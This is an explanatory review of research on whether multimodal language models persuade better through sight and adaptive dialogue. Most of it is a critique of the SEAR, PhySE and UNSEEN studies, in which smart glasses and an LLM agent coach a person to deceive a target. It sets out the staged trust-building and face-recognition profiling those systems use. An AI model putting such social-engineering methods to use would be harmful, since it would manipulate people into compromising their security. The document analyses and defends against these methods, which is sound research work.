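# Do sight and adaptive dialogue make language models more persuasive? Persuasion and social engineering by multimodal models

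## What visual grounding and adaptive strategy are, and how their effect on persuasion can be tested

Persuasion is changing what someone believes or does through communication, without force. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can persuade people through text, and the best-measured evidence comes from text trials. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) summarises what is probably the largest of these trials, in which more than 42,000 people in the UK discussed politics with a model and their attitudes moved by about ten points on a 0 to 100 scale.

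Many newer models also take in images, video and speech. This allows visual grounding, which means tying what a model says to what it has been shown, such as a face, a scene or an event. Models can also follow an adaptive strategy, choosing the next conversational move according to how the listener has responded so far. Both abilities could make a model more persuasive or better at deceiving people, but it is hard to test whether they do, mostly because products tend to combine the two.

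Writers define persuasion differently. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, use it as an umbrella term for rational persuasion, which works through relevant facts and sound reasons, and manipulation, which exploits cognitive biases or misrepresents information in ways that degrade a person's decision-making. Simon uses the word only for the rational kind. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, also includes deception, attention-grabbing and relationship-building. The umbrella sense is useful here because most experiments measure whether a model influenced people, not how fairly it did so.

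A doctor persuades rationally by explaining a vaccine's trial results and leaving the decision to the patient. A shop's chatbot manipulates a buyer if it invents a deadline to hurry them. Social engineering is deceiving someone into an action that harms their security, such as opening a link or revealing data. For example, a caller might get an office worker's password by posing as the IT department. The *social engineering* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, includes a narrow definition (tricking someone into revealing information) and a broader one that also covers fraud and involves gaining the victim's confidence and trust.

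Real conversations mix rational persuasion and manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and also shames the client's body. Manipulation doesn't require lying, since exploiting someone's guilt may not give them any false beliefs.

### How a model turns a picture into words

A vision-language model is a language model that accepts images or video as well as text. *Attention-Free and Lightweight Token Reduction for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the typical design as having three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into a series of vectors (lists of numbers). A projector converts those vectors into the format the language model uses for text. The language model then processes the converted vectors, called visual tokens, together with text tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

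LLaVA-1.5, an open model described in *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026), shrinks a picture to 336 by 336 pixels and divides it into a grid of 24 by 24 patches, so the language model receives 576 visual tokens. Gemma 3, one of the models in *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), starts from 896 by 896 pixels and 4,096 patches, then averages neighbouring patches until 256 tokens remain. Each token covers a square of 56 by 56 pixels. A face that takes up a sixteenth of the picture's width is therefore reduced to roughly one token, which leaves little room for details of expression such as a raised eyebrow. Some models recover such detail by cutting a large image into several smaller ones and encoding each separately.

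The model then writes one token at a time. With text alone, it computes the probability of each token given the ones before it, p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁). If there is an image, it also conditions on the visual tokens v, giving p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁, v), as the introductory text *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) explains. Live systems do something similar with a continuous stream. *DIVE* (2026) tests real-time audio-visual conversation with models such as Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and GPT-Realtime-2.1, which take in video and sound while they talk.

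This mechanism doesn't guarantee that a model's words are grounded in the image. A model can produce "You look tired" when the camera shows only a wall, because that sentence is likely in many conversations. To test for grounding, researchers can swap the image and check whether the words change.

### How sight might help a persuader

The simplest way sight could help a model persuade is by letting it recognise the person. A face can lead to a name, and a name to a job, an employer and a list of interests. *On the Feasibility of Using MultiModal LLMs to Execute AR Social Engineering* (2025) describes one such system, SEAR, in which smart glasses feed such cues to a deceiver during a face-to-face conversation. But once the person is identified, the persuasion comes from personalisation, which means tailoring arguments to facts about the listener such as age, views or interests. A typed profile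 could supply those facts equally well. If a system that recognises people persuades better, sight may therefore have helped only by identifying them.

Reading reactions is a more interesting route because it gives the model information that changes during the conversation, which no profile could supply. For example, the model could drop an argument when the listener frowns. The nearest clean experiment uses body signals instead of facial expressions. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people wore a virtual-reality headset while a chatbot argued against opinions they held. In some conversations, the chatbot received their heart rate and pupil size, with an instruction to infer their state and adapt. Before participants knew about the sensing, they rated the chatbot that used it 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale. Over the whole study, attitudes moved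 towards the chatbot's position in 53% of the conversations with sensing and 26% of those without.

Sight also lets a model refer to surroundings it shares with the listener. A speaker who mentions the rain on the window is evidently present and paying attention, which may raise their credibility, or how honest and competent the listener judges them to be. This could easily backfire, because a model that comments on the family photographs may seem to be spying.

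A model can also persuade by keeping its story consistent with events. A false account tends to fail when it contradicts something the listener saw, and a model that has tracked who was in which room can avoid such contradictions. This matters mainly for deception, since an honest speaker's account is already mostly consistent with events.

### What an adaptive strategy consists of

*The Future of Cognitive Strategy-enhanced Persuasive Dialogue Agents* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2024) surveys the techniques researchers have built into persuasive chatbots. Four of these techniques recur in the experiments on models.

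Pacing is the order and speed of the approach. The agent starts from a topic that interests the listener and moves towards the target in small steps. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested a version called "commitment escalation", which leads people from shared values to stated intentions to explicit pledges. Building rapport includes courtesy, empathy and attentive listening. It is linked to persuasion through credibility, and here Chen and colleagues draw on Aristotle, for whom a credible speaker displays wisdom, virtue and goodwill. In answering objections, the agent may rebut the point or concede some ground so that the other person doesn't walk away. Choosing arguments means picking the supporting evidence that best addresses this listener's doubt.

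None of these is adaptive in itself, since a telephone script can include a friendly opening, a rebuttal and a gradual build-up in a fixed order. A strategy is adaptive if a different reply from the listener would have led to a different next move. El-Sayed and colleagues argue that conversation with a model carries a new kind of risk partly because the model can adjust a manipulative approach to the user's input in real time.

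It is hard to show that adaptation caused the persuasion. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) makes this point about theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else believes and wants. In an open-ended chat, a model can succeed by modelling the listener or by using rhetoric that works on nearly everyone, and the change in opinion looks the same either way. A sharper test would give some listeners the sequence of moves the model chose for someone else. If that sequence persuaded them as well as one adapted to them, adaptation would have added nothing.

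### Seeing and being seen

Embodiment means giving the model a visible face or body, usually with a voice. The user sees the model, whether or not the model sees the user. Embodiment is separate from visual grounding, but studies often use the word "multimodal" for both.

Visual grounding and embodiment can occur separately. An assistant in a pair of glasses can process camera images without having a visible form, and an animated presenter can read out a chatbot's text without a camera. *Ex-Omni-2D* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that generates a matching video of the speaker, because existing models can understand images and answer aloud, but a spoken answer "still leaves the agent visually absent". Experiments with talking avatars, such as *Whale You Go Green?* (2026), which concerns sustainable behaviour, therefore mainly provide evidence about embodiment.

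The distinction matters because a face may persuade by itself. People attribute character and intentions to anything that seems to look at them, which is why Wei and colleagues left the avatar out of their virtual room. If an experiment compares a text chatbot with an avatar that has a camera, the avatar adds both a face and sight, and a voice if it speaks. A difference in the results could come from any of these.

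### Four kinds of outcome

Studies of persuasion also differ enough in what they measure to change the conclusion. The outcomes, from weakest to strongest, are ratings of the experience, stated willingness, measured attitude change and observed action.

A rating answers a question such as "how convincing was the chatbot?" The listener may be polite, or may be guessing at an effect that never took place. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025), which pools seven studies with outcomes ranging from ratings to compliance, warns that ratings may overstate success. They can also move on their own. When Wei and colleagues told participants about the sensors halfway through, the sensing chatbot's advantage in ratings shrank from 1.42 points to 0.33, while its advantage in shifting attitudes showed no clear change. (The disclosure always came at the same moment, so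 fatigue or practice might explain the drop, and 24 people are too few to rule out a change in the attitudes.)

Stated willingness is what people say in a survey that they would do, and the survey doesn't record whether they do it. *Expressing intentions is not climate action* (Dablander, Lange and colleagues, 2025) cites meta-analyses in which intentions explain only about 18 to 28% of the variance in behaviour. In one study it cites, only 12.8% of the households that intended to take measures against heat stress did so.

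Researchers measure attitude change by asking people the same question before and after the conversation. The better studies then subtract the change in a control group that chatted with the same model about an unrelated topic. This removes the effect of merely talking to a chatbot and answering a question twice.

Observed action is what people did. Hackenburg and colleagues counted a petition signature only when the participant had gone to a separate website, entered a name and email address, and submitted the form. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) also report "petition signing" in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, but they asked participants whether they were interested in signing anonymously, which measures stated willingness. They also asked participants to give up part of their bonus payment, which is closer to observed action.

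Their results, from 10,101 participants, depended heavily on which outcome they measured. They compared a persuading model with static information cards. On public policy, the model was better at changing beliefs and getting people to promise to sign, but not detectably better at raising donations. In finance, it affected beliefs and what people did with their money, but had no detectable effect on their willingness to consult an adviser. In health, only the belief measures differed, and one of those differences favored the cards.

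The order of the two middle outcomes, stated willingness and attitude change, is debatable. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* (O'Keefe, 2021) compared effects within 317 studies and found that messages that did better on attitudes or intentions also tended to do better on behaviour, with intentions the closest guide. That would put stated willingness above attitude change, at least for deciding which of two messages works better. Hackenburg and colleagues found no such agreement for conversations with models. The correlation between effects on attitudes and effects on real signatures was 0.05 across 15 experimental conditions and 0.18 across eight strategies. Correlations based on so few points are imprecise (with fifteen, the true value could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.55), so these are weaker evidence against O'Keefe's finding than they appear. Neither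 result justifies relying on a survey answer when a count of actions is available.

### The two-by-two experiment

The standard way to test what visual grounding and adaptive strategy each contribute is to randomly assign people to four versions of the system, one with both abilities, one with only visual grounding, one with only adaptive strategy, and one with neither. The outcome is compliance, meaning that people did what the system asked. The numbers below are invented.

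| Invented compliance rates | No adaptive strategy | Adaptive strategy |
|---|---|---|
| No visual grounding | 10% | 20% |
| Visual grounding | 14% | 30% |

Grounding raises compliance by 4 percentage points without an adaptive strategy (from 10% to 14%) and by 10 points with one (from 20% to 30%). Its average effect is (4 + 10) / 2 = 7 points. Strategy adds 10 points without grounding and 16 with it, for an average of 13.

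The interaction is the difference between grounding's effect with adaptive strategy and its effect without it, 10 − 4 = 6 points. If the two abilities' separate effects had simply added up, the full system would have reached 10 + 4 + 10 = 24% compliance, but it reached 30%. This may be because seeing a frown is of little use to a system that can't change course. That explanation should be treated with caution, because the interaction is much smaller if effects are expected to multiply. Grounding alone makes compliance 1.4 times as likely and strategy alone makes it twice as likely, which predicts 10 × 1.4 × 2 = 28% and leaves only 2 points to explain.

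If a team skips the strategy-only version to save money, three figures remain: 10% for the bare system, 14% with grounding alone, and 30% for the full system. The full system beats the bare one by 20 points, but grounding's contribution to the full system is 30% minus the missing figure, which can't be worked out from the other three. If strategy alone would have reached 20%, grounding contributes 10 points. At 30% it contributes nothing, and at 34% it lowers the result by 4 points. The 4 points that grounding adds to the bare system don't resolve this, because they measure its effect without strategy. Engineers call the missing comparison an ablation, which means removing one component from the full system to measure what it contributed.

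A study with all four cells also needs enough people in each. With 100 people per cell, the 95% margin of error on the interaction in the invented example is about 15 points, and even grounding's average effect of 7 points has a margin of about 7.5. With 1,000 people per cell, the margin on the interaction falls to just under 5 points.

In their preparatory work, Wei and colleagues ran a two-by-two experiment that crossed the body signals with the instruction to use them. Judges who did not know which version they were reading looked for signs that the chatbot was adapting to emotion. They found them in 7% of judgements with neither signals nor instruction, 3% with the signals alone, 15% with the instruction alone and over 99% with both, an interaction of about 89 points. In the persuasion experiment itself, however, the researchers switched the signals and instruction on and off together,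 so no participant argued with a chatbot that had only the instruction. The sensing chatbot asked fewer questions and made more flat statements, but an instruction to choose a tone might have produced that change without any sensor.

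## Smart glasses that prompt a deceiver in face-to-face talk: the SEAR study

SEAR (Social Engineering Augmented Reality) is a research system that coaches one person to deceive another during a face-to-face conversation. The deceiver wears augmented-reality glasses with a camera and microphone that can pass digital information to the wearer, and a language model suggests what to say. Researchers at two Chinese universities and Dublin City University built it to test whether such an attack is feasible. They released *On the Feasibility of Using MultiModal LLMs to Execute AR Social Engineering* as a preprint in April 2025, and AAAI, an association of AI researchers, published a revised version in March 2026.

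The main result is that 93.3% of participants said they would open a photo link from the person they had just talked to. This figure is hard to interpret because the researchers don't report how many people would say the same after talking to someone without the system. Later papers from an overlapping team report more measurements but also lack this comparison.

### What the system does

SEAR works in three stages. First, the glasses turn video and audio into a short description of the situation. They track the other person's face, posture and gestures, convert speech to text, and recognise nearby objects as clues to the setting (tables and computers suggest a meeting room). Sending this description to the language model uses far fewer resources than sending live video.

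Second, a vision-language model finds a profile of the person and summarises it, putting hobbies and experiences ahead of basic facts such as age. The researchers had prepared the material in advance, so the system only had to pick a participant out of that set, which is easier than identifying a stranger. Participants had consented to the collection of their online information, according to *SEAR*, a paper on the study's dataset by Yu, Ye and colleagues (2025).

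Third, an agent (a model that works through a task in steps) chooses a strategy to fit the profile and suggests what the wearer could say. A typical strategy has three stages: opening the conversation, developing shared interests and building trust. The agent adapts each suggestion to the target's last reply but keeps the stages in the same order.

The glasses record facial expressions, but it is unclear whether these influenced the conversation. The agent bases each suggestion on the profile, the conversation so far and the current stage, and the researchers give no example of a frown or a smile changing what it suggested. According to the AAAI version, a suggestion took 2.8 seconds, while building the profile took 43.3 seconds on average and happened only once, before the conversation began. SEAR therefore seems to have used sight mainly to recognise the person.

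### The experiment and the experience ratings

Sixty people aged 23 to 62 talked in simulated social settings such as coffee shops and networking events, alternating between attacker and target. According to the preprint, each person experienced three set-ups: an unaided conversation, one in which the attacker had the glasses and the model, and one in which the attacker had the full system, including the strategy agent. There were 180 conversations in total, which is consistent with each person being the target once in each set-up.

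Participants then rated their experience of each set-up on a five-point scale. The preprint reports that 46.7% chose "Very Good" when the attacker had the glasses and model but no strategy agent, and 76.7% chose it when the attacker had the full system. The first figure is probably a mistake. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *PhySE*, a follow-up to SEAR, print what appear to be the same ratings in full:

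| Set-up | Very Good (5) | Good (4) | Neutral (3) | Bad (2) | Very Bad (1) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 25.0% | 5.0% | 25.0% | 38.3% | 6.7% | 3.03 |
| Glasses plus model | 33.3% | 46.7% | 20.0% | 0% | 0% | 4.13 |
| Full SEAR | 76.7% | 20.0% | 3.3% | 0% | 0% | 4.73 |

In the table, the shares of "Very Good" and "Good" ratings for glasses plus model are swapped compared with the preprint. The AAAI version gives a mean of 4.13 for this set-up, which matches the table (5 × 0.333 + 4 × 0.467 + 3 × 0.2 = 4.13). The preprint's shares would give 4.27. If the table is right, adding the agent raised the share of "Very Good" ratings by about 43 percentage points instead of 30.

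That is a big difference, but the agent may not have caused all of it. The researchers say they rotated the roles, but they don't mention varying the order of the set-ups. If the full system always came last, people may have rated it higher because they had relaxed or got to know each other. The questions in the preprint also name what people were rating, as in "How is your experience with SEAR?", which would have made it easy to guess which version the researchers hoped would score highest. The AAAI version prints the same questions with neutral labels such as "setting D".

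Alternating the roles also meant that anyone who had already played the attacker knew the other person might be receiving suggestions. This could have made them more suspicious than a real target, or less suspicious because they knew the deception was part of a study. It may also have been unclear to participants whether they were rating the attacker's experience or the target's. Of the eleven detailed ratings of SEAR, the highest (4.67 out of 5) was for the question "With AR, do you feel more relaxed?" The researchers take this as a sign that augmented reality lowers a target's guard, but the question makes more sense for the person wearing the glasses, who is getting help with what to say.

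Few participants complained that the conversation felt artificial. The researchers report this complaint in 7.7% of the written feedback, but the preprint shows there were only 13 comments, so it came from one person. The AAAI version gives the percentage without the total, so a reader could easily take it to mean 7.7% of participants. In the ratings, six of the 60 participants found the opening of the conversation slightly contrived, and three noticed occasional artificiality in the attacker's interest in them.

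### Links, calls and trust

The researchers also asked participants what they would do if the person they had talked to contacted them later. With the full system, 93.3% said they would open a shared photo link (40% "definitely" and 53.3% "probably"). The same share said they would add the person on a social app, 91.7% would open a text message, and 85% would answer a phone call.

All of these figures record what participants said they would do. Nobody sent them a link or called them, whereas some scam trials send a harmless test message and count what people do. The questions also describe ordinary social behaviour, such as answering a call from someone you have met and liked. Most people would do that, and "Will you pick up phone call from the person?" gives them no reason to be careful. The abstract nevertheless describes 93.3% of participants as "susceptible to email phishing", although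 the question about links doesn't mention email. In the dataset paper, Yu and colleagues go further and list "93.3% phishing link clicks" among the findings.

The bigger problem is that both versions report these answers only for the full system, so the results don't show how much SEAR added. The increase would be about 3 percentage points if 90% of people would have opened a link after an unaided conversation, but about 53 if only 40% would have.

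The trust ratings have the same gap, and the text also compares them unfairly. It gives the share of participants who chose 5 before the conversation (26.7%) and the share who chose 4 or 5 afterwards (76.7%), which looks like a rise of 50 points. A chart in the AAAI version allows a proper comparison:

| Trust in the other person | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chose 5 | 26.7% | 36.7% |
| Chose 4 or 5 | 55.0% | 93.4% |

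The 76.7% in the text doesn't match the chart. It is the same as the share of people who rated SEAR "Very Good", so it may be a copying error. In the chart, average trust rose by about one point, from 3.3 to 4.3 out of 5.

Both versions of the paper give "How much do you trust the person before you have the conversation?" as the wording of both trust questions. This is probably a typing error, since participants gave very different answers to the two. Participants answered both questions after the conversation, so they rated their earlier trust from memory, and people who have just enjoyed a conversation may remember being warier than they were. More than a quarter gave the highest possible rating for their trust before the conversation, which is odd because they had not yet talked to the person. Perhaps some of them knew each other, or trusted anyone they met in a university study.

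### How much of the effect came from sight

The AAAI version adds a fourth set-up, in which the glasses provide only cues about the surroundings. The mean experience rating is 3.03 for unaided conversation, 3.33 for the glasses alone, 4.13 for glasses plus model and 4.73 for the full system. The rating therefore rises by 0.30 with the glasses, another 0.80 with the model and another 0.60 with the agent.

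With 60 ratings per set-up, the 95% margin of error on the first step is about 0.46, so the glasses alone may have made no difference. This margin treats the ratings as independent. Because the same people rated every set-up, the true margin could be smaller, but the paper doesn't give the figures needed to calculate it. The new set-up is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the study, because 60 people in four set-ups should produce 240 conversations and the AAAI version still reports 180.

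The study also lacks the strategy-only cell of the two-by-two design, in which the attacker would have the model and the agent but no glasses. For example, the attacker could type in the target's name before the conversation and receive the same profile and suggestions. If this worked as well as the glasses, sight would matter mostly because it lets an attacker approach people whose names they don't know.

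There is some evidence that smart glasses can identify strangers outside a laboratory. CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Glasses* (2026) describes two Harvard students who looked at strangers on a train through smart glasses and received their names, home addresses and family details on a phone. CaraComp sells face-recognition software, so it has an interest in making the technology sound powerful, but the SEAR researchers cite an October 2024 Forbes report on what seems to be the same case. This demonstration of identification did not measure whether the strangers became easier to deceive.

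Commercial glasses may be close to offering something similar. In *Meta's smart glasses companion app ships a complete, dormant face-recognition pipeline*, Buchodi (2026) examined the phone app for Meta's glasses and fed a test photo into its face-recognition code. The software detected the face, turned it into a list of 2,048 numbers, searched an index on the phone and reported a match. Buchodi found no evidence that the feature was active for ordinary users. Meta said it was only exploring the technology (Horne, 2026, *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize*). According to *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (Constantin, 2026), the company removed the code a day after the magazine WIRED wrote about it.

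### A faster and more adaptive version

PhySE, the follow-up from April 2026, changes two parts of SEAR. The researchers trained a vision-language model on social information to produce a profile directly from a picture, which cut the average wait from 43.3 seconds to 10.5. They also replaced the fixed stages with an agent that estimates the target's trust after every reply, so a reply can change the type of move the agent suggests as well as the topic. Depending on its estimate, the agent suggests building warmth, showing credibility or making a request, and it backs off if the target seems suspicious.

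PhySE's gain over SEAR was small. The mean experience rating was 4.83 for PhySE and 4.73 for SEAR, and the margin of error on that difference is about 0.16 (again treating the ratings as independent). SEAR's score was already so close to the maximum that the scale left little room for improvement. Yu and colleagues report that PhySE also did better on the questions about links, messages and calls. These are still survey answers, and they still only compare one version of the attack with another. PhySE's design includes a formula in which the chance of compliance rises with trust and falls with the difficulty of the request, but the researchers observed no compliance that could test it.

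PhySE does have ablations, but their results are strange. Removing the specially trained vision-language model lowered the mean experience rating to 2.93, and removing the strategy agent lowered it to 3.00, both slightly below the rating for unaided conversation. The version without the agent still had glasses and a trained model, so it should have scored somewhere near the 4.13 that SEAR's glasses and model achieved. Perhaps the reduced versions malfunctioned, or the ratings came from sessions that aren't comparable. Either way, the ablations are weak evidence of how much each part contributes to a working system, and none of them removes the glasses.

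The follow-up also seems to reuse the first study's data for comparison. The means and spreads for unaided conversation, glasses plus model and full SEAR match the AAAI version to two decimal places, as do SEAR's delays. The participants have the same average age and the same split of 28 men and 32 women. New sessions would be very unlikely to reproduce all of this. The reported total of 360 conversations would fit reuse too, with 180 from the original study and 180 from three new set-ups. If the data were reused, PhySE's advantage over SEAR comes from comparing sessions held at different times, and the follow-up doesn't independently replicate the original result.

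### Defences against this kind of attack

Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UNSEEN*, propose a defence with one layer for each of SEAR's stages. On the glasses, a gate checks every face before the rest of the system can use it. The gate converts the face into a vector z and compares it with the stored vector wᵢ of each authorised person. It lets the face through only if the best match reaches a threshold τ:

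maxᵢ cos(z, wᵢ) ≥ τ

A higher threshold keeps out more unauthorised faces but also rejects more authorised ones. The second layer is unlearning, which removes particular knowledge from a model. Here, training pushes the model's internal response to a protected person's picture towards random values, while keeping its responses to other people close to the original. The third layer is a filter that blocks suggestions about a protected person, even if they describe the person instead of naming them.

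The researchers tested UNSEEN with the same questions about willingness, again reporting 60 participants and 360 conversations. The average score for opening a photo link fell from 4.30 out of 5 with SEAR to 1.67 with the defence. The scores for the other three actions also fell by 61 to 63%. With UNSEEN, every participant said they were unlikely or very unlikely to do any of the four actions.

This is a larger effect than a defence of this kind should have. If UNSEEN only removed the attacker's help, the conversation should have been about as good as an unaided one, which scored 3.03 for experience. It scored 1.12, so nearly everyone gave the lowest rating. Delay may be one reason, since the filter took 12.5 seconds on average, compared with 2.8 seconds for SEAR's agent. People who have just had a terrible conversation probably won't want a phone call from the other person, whatever information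 the glasses had about them. A real attacker in this position could take the glasses off and do as well as someone without them.

The useful comparison is therefore between UNSEEN and unaided conversation. Yu and colleagues may well have the data for it, since they list unaided conversation among their set-ups and describe asking about willingness after each interaction. But they report willingness only for SEAR and UNSEEN, and the SEAR percentages are identical to those in the original study.

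UNSEEN's test also changed the attack. SEAR looks up profiles in a database, which unlearning can't erase. In the UNSEEN version, the model generated the profile from its own knowledge, so part of the fall in willingness could be due to a weaker attacker.

In tests of the separate layers, removing the face gate raised the experience score from 1.12 to 2.22, compared with 1.70 for removing the unlearning and 1.60 for removing the filter. This fits the idea that recognising the target is the most important thing the glasses do. But the method is described as using versions with only one layer switched on, while the results are for versions with one layer switched off, so it isn't clear what participants experienced. The timing figures also contain errors. The gate's average delay is listed as 612 milliseconds, but the same table lists 90% of delays as below 421 milliseconds and the longest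 as 741, which would make the average at most about 453.

A more basic problem is that the attacker chooses the equipment. SEAR's model and agent ran on the researchers' own server, and an attacker with a similar setup could leave out the unlearning and the filter. The face gate is harder to avoid because the manufacturer would build it into the glasses, although Yu and colleagues acknowledge that someone could modify the device to bypass it.

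Other privacy tools for smart glasses mostly protect bystanders. The survey *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026) describes a system that, in a 16-person test, shielded 98.14% of bystanders while keeping access to 96.27% of the people the wearer was interacting with. SEAR's target is someone the wearer is talking to, so a system like this would leave them exposed by design.

Recording lights are meant to warn everyone, but *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of wearers and bystanders, found that even experienced wearers didn't consider them sufficient. Horne notes that some people disable the light on Ray-Ban Meta glasses to film in secret. A target who saw a working light would still learn only that the camera was on, not that the wearer was receiving a profile and suggestions.

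## What models can read from faces, gestures and persuasive images

Sight can help a model persuade people only if the model interprets what it sees correctly. SEAR's glasses recorded faces and voices, but the study doesn't show whether the model understood them. Other researchers have tested how well models read people and judge images. In tests on recorded games, models were poor at telling lies from true statements, and one small model did much worse when it had more to look at. With persuasive images, models usually recognise what a picture shows but call too many pictures persuasive.

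### Recognising persuasion strategies on video

In *Werewolf Among Us*, Lai, Liu and colleagues (2022) released what they describe as the first video dataset for studying persuasion. It covers 199 recorded games from YouTube and Ego4D, a research collection of everyday video. Nearly all are games of One Night Ultimate Werewolf. Players receive secret roles, some of them swap cards while everyone's eyes are closed, and then they argue about whom to vote out. The werewolves have to lie because they lose if the group votes one of them out.

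Annotators labelled 26,647 utterances with six strategies: declaring one's role, accusing, questioning, defending, giving evidence and calling for action. The researchers then trained language models of the time, such as BERT, to recognise them from the transcript alone or from the transcript and the matching video clip. They scored the models by F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if a model finds most examples of a strategy and rarely applies the label wrongly.

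Video raised the average F1 score slightly, by 0.2 to 2.2 points depending on the model and the source of the games, with a mean gain of about 1 point. Giving the models the five preceding utterances instead added about 1.6 points. The researchers suggest that video was most useful for accusations, questions and calls for action because people point or raise their hands when they make them. This is plausible, but on the Ego4D games, one of the three models became slightly worse at recognising accusations and questions when it had video.

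The players' strategies were also poor predictors of who would persuade whom. Lai and colleagues tried to predict whether one player would vote against another, using both players' strategies and the voter's starting role. Their model ranked a real vote above a non-vote 54.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Telling true statements from lies

Telling whether an accusation is sincere is harder than recognising it as an accusation. To test this, Kang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Can MLLMs Read the Room?*, labelled 2,360 utterances from the same recordings as true, false or neutral. A statement counts as true if it follows from what the speaker knew at that moment and false if it contradicts that knowledge, so an honest mistake does not count as false. Questions, guesses and opinions are neutral.

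The game makes these labels unusually reliable because annotators could record what each player did during the night. Gemini 2.5 Pro then labelled the utterances using those records and the game's rules. People checked the labels for a fifth of the Ego4D utterances and agreed with 96.6% of those labels.

The researchers tested 12 models. The table shows some of the results for the Ego4D games, along with two simple baselines.

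| | Accuracy on all utterances | Accuracy on true and false statements |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering "neutral" | 84.5% | 0% |
| Random guessing | 33.5% | 33.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 76.4% | 33.9% |
| GPT-4o | 74.0% | 27.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 71.7% | 4.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 69.7% | 10.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.6% | 26.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.3% | 39.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 51.2% | 68.5% |

None of the models was as accurate overall as a program that always answers "neutral". The second column is more informative because it leaves out the neutral utterances, and most models did no better there than random guessing. Llama scored 68.5% but didn't correctly identify a single lie. Most of the factual claims were true, and it probably called most of them true.

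These scores are weak evidence that models misread faces. According to the task description, models receive an image and audio, but the scores for GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-VL are identical to the paper's later scores for the transcript alone. Llama-3-8B can't process images. The main comparison therefore seems to test, at least in part, how well models detect lies in text.

The better evidence comes from experiments that changed what GPT-4o-mini received. Of the 819 Ego4D utterances, 84.5% are neutral, which leaves 127 true or false statements. Converting the paper's percentages into counts gives the following results:

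| What GPT-4o-mini received | Correct answers out of 127 |
|---|---|
| Transcript, plus running notes on what each player knows | 53 |
| Transcript | 50 |
| Transcript and one video frame | 49 |
| Transcript and three video frames | 45 |
| Transcript and cues from the face | 41 |
| Transcript and cues from face, body and voice | 19 |
| Current utterance only, without the earlier conversation | 17 |

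The drop from 50 to 19 is too large to be chance, though a difference of a few statements could easily be. The researchers suggest that the extra cues acted as noise. The earlier conversation was far more useful than any visual input, presumably because a lie in this game tends to contradict something another player has said.

Kang and colleagues nevertheless conclude from the single-frame test that judging deception requires visual cues. Adding one frame raised the model's average F1 score across the three labels by 2.5 points. But the model classified about 25 more utterances correctly overall and one fewer of the true or false statements, so the whole improvement came from neutral utterances. The frame may have helped it recognise questions or jokes, which is useful but isn't lie detection. For recognising persuasion strategies, the same frame lowered the model's average F1 score from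 53.9 to 51.1.

These results may not generalise. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and newer models may do better. The only other model in the tests of facial, bodily and vocal cues was Qwen2.5-VL, which also became less accurate on true and false statements. The study doesn't report how well people do on the same task, so it is unclear how much information the faces contained. The experiments also didn't test whether models can notice that a listener looks bored or doubtful. A persuader needs this skill, and it is easier than lie detection because the listener need not be hiding anything.

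### Acting on how an opponent looks

Models do better when the visual cues are obvious. In *Kiss up, Kick down*, Sun, Lee and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku rate the aggressiveness of 5,185 fantasy avatars on a seven-point scale. The models' ratings correlated strongly with the average rating of ten people (0.87 for GPT-4o and 0.84 for Haiku). Both people and models rated avatars with weapons or visible teeth as more aggressive, and smiling avatars as less aggressive.

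The researchers then gave each model an avatar as its own appearance and had it play an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Against a scripted opponent, GPT-4o tried to keep about $0.86 more for each extra point of aggressiveness in its avatar, and Haiku about $1.66 more. An assigned picture can therefore change how a model bargains, even without written instructions to be aggressive.

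In a second experiment, two copies of a model played each other, and each could see both avatars. When GPT-4o had the mildest type of avatar, it tried to keep an average of $57.11 against an equally mild opponent and $51.77 against the most aggressive type. Haiku took the opponent's appearance into account only after the opponent had rejected an offer. GPT-4o's behaviour is a simple case of a model choosing its approach according to what it sees, but each picture stayed the same throughout the game, so the model never had to read a reaction. No person took part in the bargaining.

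### Images with ratings from the people who saw them

The second ability, judging images, matters if a model selects or creates a picture to support its message. Much of the research uses the Personalized Visual Persuasion dataset from *PVP* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025). The dataset was built from 28,454 images and 596 messages such as "Do not smoke". Half of the planned images came from a Google search and half from DALL·E, an image generator.

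Each image follows one of nine strategies. Four show a good result of the behaviour: a practical benefit, a pleasant feeling for the viewer, a pleasant feeling for other people, or a better impression on others. Another four show the corresponding bad results of not doing it. The ninth shows that many people already behave this way.

Four people rated each image from 0 to 10 for how strongly it motivated them to adopt the behaviour. The 2,521 raters, all Korean, also answered questionnaires about their personality, values and habits. Images that showed the viewer feeling bad had the highest average rating (5.83), and images that showed the viewer making a bad impression had the lowest (3.73).

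Models predicted these ratings poorly. The correlation between GPT-4o's predictions and individual ratings was 0.19, where 1 would be perfect. Llama-3-8B, a much smaller model, reached 0.25 after training on the dataset, although it worked from written descriptions of the images. The trained model reached 0.23 without information about the viewer's values, so this kind of personalisation added little.

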